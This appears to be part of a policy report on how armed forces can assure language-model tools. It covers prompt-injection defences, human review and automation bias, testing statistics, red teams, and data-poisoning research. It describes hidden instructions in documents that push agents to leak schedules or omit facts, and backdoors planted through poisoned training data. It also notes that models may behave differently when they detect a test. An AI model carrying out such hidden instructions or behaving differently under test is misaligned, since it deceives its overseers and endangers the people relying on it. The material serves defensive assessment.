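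The drawbacks are particularly serious for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so its plans must include steps for handling pop-ups, missing buttons and failed clicks. Foerster and colleagues found that these plans needed about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for agents that use tools with defined functions. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance, though some smaller models improved. Policies are also hard to write for such agents, because a click at certain coordinates might save a draft or delete a file. An army that wants enforceable limits should therefore prefer agents whose tools have defined functions, such as "send this text to this officer".

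### Whether a restricted agent is still worth having

Armed forces buy agents so that staff don't have to specify every step, and a design that requires every step in advance seems to defeat that purpose. The objection is serious, because completed tasks dropped from 83 to 35. An office with that result might reasonably decide that the agent wasn't worth the trouble, or be tempted to switch off the policies.

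But planning first reduces a model's usefulness much more for some tasks than for others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an e-mail assistant should rarely need outside text to decide which actions it takes or in what order. Such an assistant would lose little by planning first, provided the planner can write flexible enough plans. Planning first suits the liaison office, which knows before it opens a report that it wants a summary sent to certain officers, but not a technician tracing a fault through a network, where each result determines what to look at next.

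Progent, a looser option included in the false-data tests, restricts an agent's tool calls by policy but doesn't separate the planner from the text. With it, the agent completed 81.4% of the tasks, close to the 86.5% it completed without protection, but 22.2% of the attacks still succeeded. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that books meeting rooms, but it would be far too high for one that can send convoy schedules.

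Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents that rely on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend agents built for particular applications instead. An army would then need several narrow agents rather than one general one, which takes more work because each needs its own policies, written and maintained by someone. The better results of the strongest models suggest that planning ahead may have fewer drawbacks in future, but someone will still have to decide who is allowed to read a timetable.

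The liaison office could keep much of the benefit by splitting the work between two agents. One reads the partner's report and can only write a summary for the officer. The other can search the office's files and send messages, but it never opens the report or the summary. If the officer decides the engineer should have the timetable, he looks up the address in the office's own directory and gives the second agent the order in his own words. A hidden line in the report can then no longer, on its own, cause an agent to send the timetable to the enemy. The extra step takes perhaps a minute, and a false summary could still persuade the officer to send the timetable when he shouldn't.

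## When human review counts as a safeguard

In the liaison office, the last protection against a false summary is the officer who reads it. Many plans for using language models also rely on a person at the end to catch the software's errors. How much that person helps depends on what he can check and on what "human oversight" means in the plan, since people use the phrase for four different jobs.

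### Four jobs with one name

Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to read road reports and recommend new routes for supply convoys. An officer could approve each change before the drivers receive it. A wrong recommendation can then do harm only if the officer accepts it, but the officer has to look at every one.

He could instead supervise while software sends the changes straight to the drivers. He watches a map and can stop any convoy. This works only if he notices a mistake and his order arrives in time. He has a fair chance of stopping trucks that the model sends towards a weak bridge 40 minutes away. But he can't stop an agent from e-mailing the route to the wrong address, because the message has gone before he sees it in the log.

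Somebody could also check a sample of the changes the next morning against what the drivers found. That is too late for yesterday's convoy, but it may reveal that the model regularly misreads load limits. The check requires records and staff assigned to read them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials involved in building ten military AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the projects continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The group that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

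Finally, a commander can bear formal responsibility for the routes without looking at any of them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, a June 2026 order on AI in national security, keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy. Accountability gives a commander a good reason to organise real checks, but it doesn't catch errors by itself.

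Military writers describe approval as having a human "in the loop" and supervision as having one "on the loop". American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates a move from approval towards supervision, with systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, also quotes a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine describes a future change, but the assurance would be much weaker if "in the loop" came to include people who only watch.

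### What approval requires

Approval adds protection only if the reviewer would act differently when the recommendation is wrong. The reviewer needs time, independent evidence, competence and the authority to refuse.

A human reviewer needs enough time to check an AI system's recommendation, which usually takes longer than reading it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks of automated advice when they have a lot on their minds, as officers in a headquarters usually do.

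Independent evidence is information that didn't pass through the model, so a second summary by the same model doesn't count. For a convoy route, it could be the engineers' own record of a bridge on the route, a recent photograph of it or a call to a driver who crossed it that morning.

A competent reviewer knows what a bad route looks like and how this tool tends to fail. An officer who planned routes by hand for years can recognise a bad route, but a successor who has only approved the model's routes may not be able to.

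A reviewer must also be able to refuse without penalty, even a small one. If approving a route takes one click while refusing it takes a form and an argument with an impatient operations officer, most reviewers will learn to approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer errors.

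The Pentagon's rules for AI-written software, in force since September 2026, come close to meeting these conditions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat such code as unverified input and put it through much the same review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and has test results to go on as well as the model's description of its work. The rules also require review of any tests that an AI tool writes, which makes it harder for faulty code to pass because a model wrote its own tests.

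### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested it on 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 young people with some university education, drawn from the 9,000 adults in nine countries who had done the same task in a 2022 survey for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

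In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to answer correctly. Cadets still switched from a correct answer to the algorithm's wrong one in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those shares include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the shares estimated with the researchers' statistical model are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

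Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues had decided at random whether each piece of advice was correct, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. They still interpret the difference as well-calibrated trust. Claims of testing are usually somewhat informative in practice, but a supplier can also make them to win a contract.

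Doctors show the same tendency. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They reversed their first judgement to agree with the AI system in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, but in 38 (about 7% of all assessments) they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, though it seemed to make the errors larger. This is some evidence against the claim that busy people check less, but the numbers are small.

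*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four negative results came from experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker effects. Laboratory figures may therefore exaggerate the problem for a motivated expert, though a tired officer working through a long queue may have more in common with the online workers.

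People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common cause of such distrust. A warning system that raises many of them can therefore lead people to ignore its correct warnings.

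Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 easy rounds should have included it. The researchers counted 516, so their count seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. They call the measure a proxy that can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

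Neither the cadets nor the doctors were reading advice written by a language model, and the evidence on such advice is less direct. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which fluent help from language models left people feeling they understood a lot when they had learned the least. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make a model's advice more credible. Both suggest the danger is at least as great as with an algorithm that only labels an aircraft "enemy", but neither gives a rate that an army could use in planning.

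### Seventy-two seconds per recommendation

Suppose one officer has to approve 400 route changes in an eight-hour shift. He has an average of 72 seconds for each, or 63 if meals and handovers take an hour. If 100 changes arrive in one busy hour, he has an average of 36 seconds for each of those.

A recommendation of 150 words takes about 40 seconds to read, which leaves the reviewer roughly half a minute to check it. In that time he can compare a truck's weight with a bridge's load limit, if the screen shows both figures from the engineers' database. He can also see that a road report is nine days old, or that the route crosses an area closed to traffic. He doesn't have time to phone the engineers, read a 12-page reconnaissance report, have a villager's message translated again, or work out whether two reports of a clear road came from the same driver.

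If a proper check takes 12 minutes, one reviewer can check 40 recommended changes in a shift, and the headquarters would need ten reviewers to check all 400. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, the queue contains eight errors. A reviewer who fully checked 40 recommendations chosen at random would see fewer than one of those errors on average, and would have to catch the others at a glance.

The reviewer would do better to concentrate on the most dangerous route changes. He could spend 12 minutes on each of the 25 that send a convoy down a road nobody has used that week, which would take five hours and leave about 29 seconds for each of the other 375. This is a sensible way to divide a shift, but the headquarters should then stop describing the 375 as reviewed. It needs other protection for them, such as software that rejects any route over a bridge too weak for the trucks.

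Pressure of this kind is likely because armies adopt these tools partly to do more with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study of Maven, an American targeting system, in which a corps using 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Each person is then responsible, on average, for about a hundred times as much output. Reviewers may still have more than a few seconds for each decision. Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to say that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on strikes proposed by a system called Lavender. The pace depends on what commanders demand, so they can slow it down.

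### "Appropriate" judgement in the American directive

The best-known American rule on human judgement is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes an American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. The policy calls for broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than requiring manual control. A commander might therefore exercise appropriate judgement by switching on a missile-defence system for a certain area and period, without approving each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained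 that the 2023 revision kept this wording from the 2012 version and missed a chance to clarify it.

The directive may have changed since. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth what would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, but public reporting doesn't make clear whether the department has issued the update. The law requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress may learn of an update before the public does. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the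 directive.

Even the 2023 text may not cover a language model that only gives advice. It applies to weapon systems and explicitly excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Suppose a model on an office computer reads 3,000 reports and lists 30 buildings to attack. An officer picks one, and a crew fires a guided missile at it. The missile is a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, because a person selected its target. The model fires nothing, so the directive probably doesn't cover it. The directive's definitions don't depend on how long the officer took to decide or whether he saw anything except the model's list.

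The directive does, however, count a weapon as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets the operator has selected. A model built into a weapon's targeting software could therefore fall under the directive while an identical model on a staff computer did not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the chain of steps leading to an attack as a weapon system would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for keeping the basic structure but using the update to tighten the terms.

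The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to the officer's decision. But the directive's requirement for realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries" does not cover the advisory model, even though a model that reads enemy documents needs that kind of testing.

### An unreliable model with a person behind it

Officials often defend using an unreliable model by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This argument is sound if the person can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and a short calculation shows how much the value of human review depends on that ability.

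Suppose 90% of the route recommendations are right, or odds of 9 to 1. A reviewer who compares each one with the engineers' records approves 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Among the routes he approves, the odds are 9 × 0.95 to 1 × 0.20, or about 43 to 1, so almost 98% are right. Another reviewer sees only the model's summary, in which a wrong route looks as good as a right one, so he approves 95% of both. The odds stay at 9 to 1, so 10% of the routes he approves are still wrong, and his review has added delay and a false sense of security.

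A summary can mislead even a careful reader if it omits an important detail, such as the word "may" in the message about the old mill. Asking the model to explain its recommendation only produces more text from the same model. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much.

The problem is worse when an attacker has misled the model, because the attacker may also influence what the reviewer reads. An agent following a hidden instruction might display "Send the weekly update to our partner?" when the attachment is the convoy schedule. Ordinary software should therefore build the approval screen from the action itself, so the reviewer can refuse based on facts the model didn't write. The screen should show the exact address and the name of each file, and warn the reviewer if the address isn't in the office's directory.

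Replacing the officer with a second model might not help. *Trusting the Tool* treats over-reliance as a risk for models too, and tests whether a language model that audits software relies too heavily on the assurances of an automatic checking tool.

Better models may also make reviewers less alert. A review of earlier studies, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a supplier's upgrade cuts a model's error rate from 5% to 1%, but reviewers who have grown used to its being right now catch only 30% of its errors instead of 80%. The share of outputs with an uncaught error then falls from 1% to 0.7%, a much smaller improvement than the fivefold drop in the model's error rate.

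### What good design and training can add

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that these failures come from poorly organised review. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI probably helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also gave 77% correct answers in the practice rounds, against the public's 52%, and took the test three years after the public did. However, the gap in following wrong advice remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and attitudes to AI.

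Training can also be too short. Kahn and colleagues report that automation bias in the nine-country survey followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their grasp of a subject. A one-hour introduction might therefore make staff trust the tool more without making them better at spotting its errors. They would probably gain more from working through cases where the headquarters' own tool was wrong.

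The most promising change to review is to have people decide before they see the model's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. People seem to judge the quality of their own answers reasonably well. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people completed a ten-round experiment. In the first stage, they answered about 62% of questions correctly and put their confidence at about 64% on average. A reviewer could therefore record his choice of route, and how sure he is of it, before he opens the recommendation.

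The cadets and the doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the model's, which may be one reason their error rates were fairly low. An officer who sees the model's answer first could do worse. But deciding before seeing it means doing much of the task by hand, which removes part of the time saving. This is impossible for all 400 routes at 72 seconds each, though it is practical for the 25 most dangerous.

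Explanations can also help, but only when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance in that case. A reviewer can easily check "Bridge limit 30 tonnes, trucks 24 tonnes" against a linked engineers' record, but not a fluent paragraph on why the northern road is preferable.

None of this guarantees that a person and a model together do better than the person alone. When the doctors changed their minds, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, though that balance depends on how often the advice was wrong. The headquarters should plant known errors in the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 45 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. Some of the planted errors should read well and be detectable only by checking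 the original report. Reviewers should encounter the errors while working at normal speed, both early and late in the shift. If a reviewer approves a planted route, software must remove it before it reaches a driver.

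## What evidence shows that a system is fit for its use

If reviewers at a headquarters catch 45 of 50 planted errors, that is useful evidence of how well they catch mistakes. To decide whether to use the model for a particular job, someone has to consider that evidence alongside how often the model is wrong, what an enemy could make it do and how much harm an uncaught error would cause.

Assurance is justified confidence in a system for a particular job, and a test provides only part of the support for it. If a model summarises 290 of 300 test documents correctly, that is little evidence of how well it will work for a unit whose documents are very different. A certificate records that some body found a product to meet a standard on a certain date, but the standard may not cover accuracy, as with the clearance of the GenAI.mil products. A customer can't judge a supplier's claim that its model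 resists manipulation without knowing who attacked the model in testing and for how long.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which sets the British rules for military AI, separates verification from validation. Verification shows that a system meets its written requirements, and validation shows that it meets the user's needs. A summariser could always meet a requirement to stay under 100 words and still be useless because it drops the place names. The rules also tie dependability to a defined operating context, and warn that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside that context or guarantee that it will be error-free inside it.

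### An assurance case for a summariser

In the earlier example, an intelligence unit captures a laptop with 2,000 documents, and its linguists can read only 200 before the information is out of date. The unit wants a language model on a closed network to summarise all 2,000 so that the linguists can choose which to read.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West stress in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that a safety case covers a specific application in a defined environment. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation sharply critical of how the AI industry sells to the military.

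For the summariser, the claim might be: "From January to June, linguists in this unit may use version 4 of the tool to decide which captured documents to read first." The claim also includes the conditions of use. The documents are in two named languages and no longer than 30 pages. The model reads one document per prompt and has no tools. Nobody changes the version without a new approval, and a linguist reads the original before anything from a summary enters a report.

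The unit then needs sub-claims, evidence for each, and a list of defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: at most 1% of summaries omit or distort something that would have made a linguist open the document | Two linguists compare 300 summaries with the originals | A new dialect, poor scans, graders who overlook omissions |
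| Leakage: no summary shows readers anything they may not see | Inspection of permissions and network connections, attempts to obtain other documents | Secrets in the model's training data, summaries left in a shared folder |
| Manipulation: a hostile document can spoil only its own summary | Inspection of the software that gives the model one document at a time, attacks by skilled testers | Text carried over from one prompt to the next |

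The conditions of use are weakest when manipulation makes a summary inaccurate. Reading the original protects the unit against a false statement in a summary, but not against an omission, because people don't open a document whose summary looks dull. If the enemy hides an instruction in a document telling the system to leave out a certain bridge, the unit can follow every condition of use and still miss the bridge.

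The unit could spend 40 of its 200 readings on documents picked at random from the 1,840 that the linguists would otherwise skip. If 20 of those 1,840 contain the hidden instruction, the linguists have about a 36% chance of opening at least one. If only one does, the chance is about 2%. Random reading therefore has a fair chance of revealing a widespread fault but is unlikely to find a single well-aimed document. The unit should add a condition that if the summaries don't mention the bridge, nobody may treat that as evidence that the laptop held nothing about it. A commander must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

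Evidence about input-level defences belongs under manipulation. If the unit strips hidden text and runs a classifier, it can report how many hostile documents still distorted their summaries when testers attacked the whole system. The unit can then check how much the case depends on this evidence by removing it and seeing which sub-claims still hold. The leakage argument still holds because it rests on permissions, and so does the argument that a hostile document can spoil only its own summary. Only the number of spoiled summaries the unit should expect changes. The filter is useful support here, but it would be essential to the case if the same model could send e-mail to any address and only the classifier could prevent a hidden instruction from causing a leak.

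Leonardo, a defence supplier with a cyber-security business, tells customers that constraining a tool's inputs will constrain its outputs. This is true of a form field that accepts only a date, but much less so of a 30-page letter in ordinary language. Filters can also reduce accuracy by deleting genuine orders that look like attacks, so the linguists should grade their 300 summaries with the filter on.

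### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the linguists find nothing wrong with any of the 300 summaries. If the tool fails on each document with probability p, the chance that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. So 300 tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 support one below about 0.1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is about 1.6% for 300 tests.

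Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how many summaries the system produces and how much harm a bad one could do. For a laptop with 2,000 documents, 1% means about 20 bad summaries, and 0.1% means two. For comparison, the table below shows the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective functions such as an emergency shutdown, as set out by Khlaaf and Myers West. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the upper limit of each level.

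| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure each time the function is needed | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

The table shows how quickly testing time grows. If a linguist needs ten minutes to compare a summary with its original, 300 tests take 50 hours, 3,000 take 500 hours, and 30,000 would take one person about two and a half years. A summariser differs from an emergency shutdown, though, and engineers also examine how a protective system works rather than only counting tests.

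The bound also requires the tests to be independent and representative, which is harder to achieve than running many tests. Three hundred documents from 30 laptops may amount to only 30 tests if the model tends to fail on everything one owner wrote, and the bound is then 10%. If the unit leaves out bad scans because they are tedious to grade, the result doesn't apply to bad scans. If graders notice only half of the failures, the true bound rises from 1% to 2%.

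Developers can unintentionally make a test less reliable by adjusting the model's instructions until all 300 summaries come out right. The perfect score is then weak evidence that the model will summarise new documents correctly. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires separate data for training, the developers' own tests and final verification, and says that a separate team uses the verification data.

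The chance of error also grows when a case combines several bounds. If a case rests on three statistical sub-claims, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 15%. An honest case reports the three results separately and doesn't claim 95% confidence overall.

### Attackers and updates

The 3/n rule applies to the average failure rate on documents like those in the test, but an enemy can deliberately write different ones. If a model fails on one wording in a billion, 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows that wording can make the model fail every time.

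In the secret-extraction experiment by Deep and colleagues, the 250 attacks in the short test would have supported an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of complete failures if they had been a random sample. The most durable defence that relied on the model later failed after about 2,770 attacks, a rate of only 0.04%. That rate is consistent with the bound, but the bound is the wrong measure of security against an attacker, who has no reason to go back to failed prompts after finding one that works.

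The failure also came with little warning. Scores stayed near zero for a long time, with an occasional minor leak, then jumped in a single round to the level at which the model gave away nearly everything. A tester who stopped a week too early would have seen flat scores and called the system stable.

A system can also pass a test because the test can't detect the failure. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks from their output filter in six runs of 5,000 attacks each. (They count 15,000 attacks in total, but six such runs make 30,000.) The filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches, so both could have missed a reworded secret, and the results provide very little evidence about that kind of leak.

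The bound also stops being valid after a model update, because the unit tested a different system. The British rules require tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, because a model can lose one ability while gaining another. They also require the owner to show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantial change to the surrounding system, such as a new processor or operating system. The documents can also change. If the enemy adopts new code words in March, tests run in January no longer represent what the model reads.

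With a hosted commercial model, the supplier may make such changes several times a year. The unit could run the old and new versions on the same 300 documents and have linguists grade only the summaries that differ in substance. This takes much less work than starting again, but it works only if the contract requires the supplier to announce changes and keep the old version available.

### Red teams and trials with real users

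A clean result on random documents doesn't show whether the system can resist an enemy, so the unit needs testers who act as one. In security work, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to see whether its defenders notice and respond. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that in AI the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, with no particular use in mind. They are right that a list of prompts that drew offensive answers from a chatbot won't help the intelligence unit.

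A useful red team would write hostile documents, put them on a laptop and let the unit process it like any other. The testers should know the model and the filter, since a capable enemy may find out what they are. Before the test, they and the unit should agree on what counts as success, for example that the bridge is missing from the summary and no linguist opens the document. Afterwards, the testers should report every attempt, including failures, and whether anybody noticed. If they fail for three weeks, the unit has learned that these testers couldn't succeed in that time. It can't calculate a failure rate from that, but the result is still better evidence than a test on 3,000 harmless documents. Leonardo recommends repeating such attacks regularly because attackers improve. The advice is sound, though the company would gain if it were followed.

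Operational testing measures whether the tool helps real users in realistic conditions. One team could go through the documents on a laptop using the summariser while another goes through a copy without it, both under the same deadline. If a third team has already found the 50 most important documents, the unit can count how many of them each team finds. The team with the summariser could find fewer even if the summaries are excellent, for instance because its linguists spend their time reading summaries instead of documents.

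Defence bodies have published little about tests of this sort on language models. The US Department of Defense created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate such models for military use. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, it assessed general capabilities instead of following established safety practice, and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" whose test methods remain largely unknown. They write as critics, and the undisclosed methods may be sound. The security checks on ChatGPT before it joined GenAI.mil have been made public only in outline, without the findings. More than a year before that portal opened, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, then the US Navy's chief information officer, publicly warned that commercial language models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

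An outsider therefore can't tell whether the department solved the problems she had in mind, decided to accept them or stopped asking. The department could publish the design of its tests, the number of attempts and the broad result without revealing which wording worked.

### The Pentagon's testing office

The department's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It previously had 94 staff, including 82 civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audited the cuts in 2026, uses a baseline of 126 authorised civilian posts. Both civilian figures could be correct if many of the authorised posts were vacant.

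Staffing recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. The number had previously stayed between 237 and 266 for years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation. But staff told the auditors that each of them now covered more programmes, often outside their own field. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying equipment, and staff feared that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

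GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but did not identify a case in which this had happened. Its figures also cover programmes of every kind, so they don't show how much attention language models receive. Hegseth has said openly, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument has some merit, because soldiers who wait years for a good tool run risks in the meantime. But a department also needs testing to find out whether accepting more acquisition risk has reduced operational risk or increased it.

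In 2026 the office removed its annual reports from public view. Readers now need a common access card, even for reports that had been public for years. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official who said adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses. That danger is real, and it resembles the readiness assessment that no single document contained. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross object that publication helps ensure the department fixes serious faults before they hurt anyone. Removing all the reports protects the details but also prevents independent researchers from learning whether a test took place.

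### What a buyer can't inspect

Even a well-staffed testing office can observe what a commercial language model does, but usually not the data it was trained on. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) point out that military and safety-critical systems require traceability, which means documenting every component through development and manufacture. They argue that commercial models lack traceability for both the data and the many people who label data or rate answers. Any of those people could introduce a fault, on purpose or by accident.

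The British rules require the Ministry of Defence to have assurance and records of where all training and test data came from, partly to rule out vulnerabilities that an adversary has planted. A supplier that keeps its training data secret can hardly meet this requirement. The rules allow exceptions if officials assess and manage the added risk, but the assurance case should then list the missing records as a gap, however extensive the test results are.

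In data poisoning, an attacker puts documents on the public web, a developer collects them for training, and the model learns a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

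Headlines about "250 documents" tend to omit the result's limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the linguist would at least notice if a model did so on a captured letter. The largest model tested was small compared with the leading commercial ones. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether any of the backdoors would survive the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

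Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models with up to 4 billion parameters by poisoning their initial training data. The backdoor survived when they then trained the models as agents on clean data only. With one kind of trigger, the largest model carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on about 93% of test requests, and with another kind on about 10%. Without a trigger it almost never did, and its scores on ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

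Those figures come from a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 100 million tokens, over 200 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still sometimes worked with about 500,000 tokens, roughly as many as those documents contained. Success rose with model size across the three sizes tested, but extending that trend to a model hundreds of times larger would require more evidence.

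For the intelligence unit, a backdoor has the same consequence as the enemy's secret wording. Three thousand clean tests can't rule out a backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. The conditions of use give more protection. A summariser with no tools can't run a planted command, though a backdoor could still make it omit a certain place name. A plain keyword search might expose the omission, as might a second model from another supplier, provided the two models didn't learn from the same poisoned pages.

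Somebody could also tamper with the finished model, which is a file of numbers. If the unit receives that file, it can compute a digital fingerprint and compare it with one the supplier has signed. A match shows that nobody changed the file after the supplier signed it, but not that the supplier's version was sound. The unit should also refuse file formats that can carry program code. If the model is hosted, the unit has no file to check and must rely on the host to check it.

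Finally, a system may behave differently during testing. In 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. A poisoned model can likewise behave well in tests that lack its trigger. A language model could also respond to signs of a test without anyone having planned it, since invented documents tend to be tidier than real ones and full of stock names. The unit can check for such signs by asking a few linguists to sort a mixed pile into real and test documents. If they can do it, the model may be able to as well. Putting the test documents into the daily queue, with the same formats and smudges as real ones, removes many of those signs.

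### Whether a commercial model can ever qualify

Khlaaf and her co-authors conclude that commercial general-purpose models fall short of the standards that safety-critical and defence systems must normally meet. They suggest that it "may be impossible" to guarantee that these models are secure enough for military deployment, and that armed forces may have to keep military AI separate from commercial models. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* goes further and argues for a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is enough evidence.

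Khlaaf and Myers West argue that high scores on puzzles or general knowledge, which suppliers offer as evidence, do not show that a model can help select targets. Aviation authorities, for comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West also want society to set the acceptable level of risk before developers measure it, because the companies that sell the models now largely set their own limits. The intelligence unit can apply the same principle on a small scale by fixing its 1% limit before it sees the test results.

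The usual reply is that a unit can gather evidence for one narrow use of a general-purpose model and block the others, without having to show that the model is safe for everything. The UK Ministry of Defence takes roughly this view. It accepts that some systems can tolerate wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, and that testing can reveal the level of risk even when nobody can explain a particular output. Its rules also forbid adopting AI where the assurance process itself is too uncertain.

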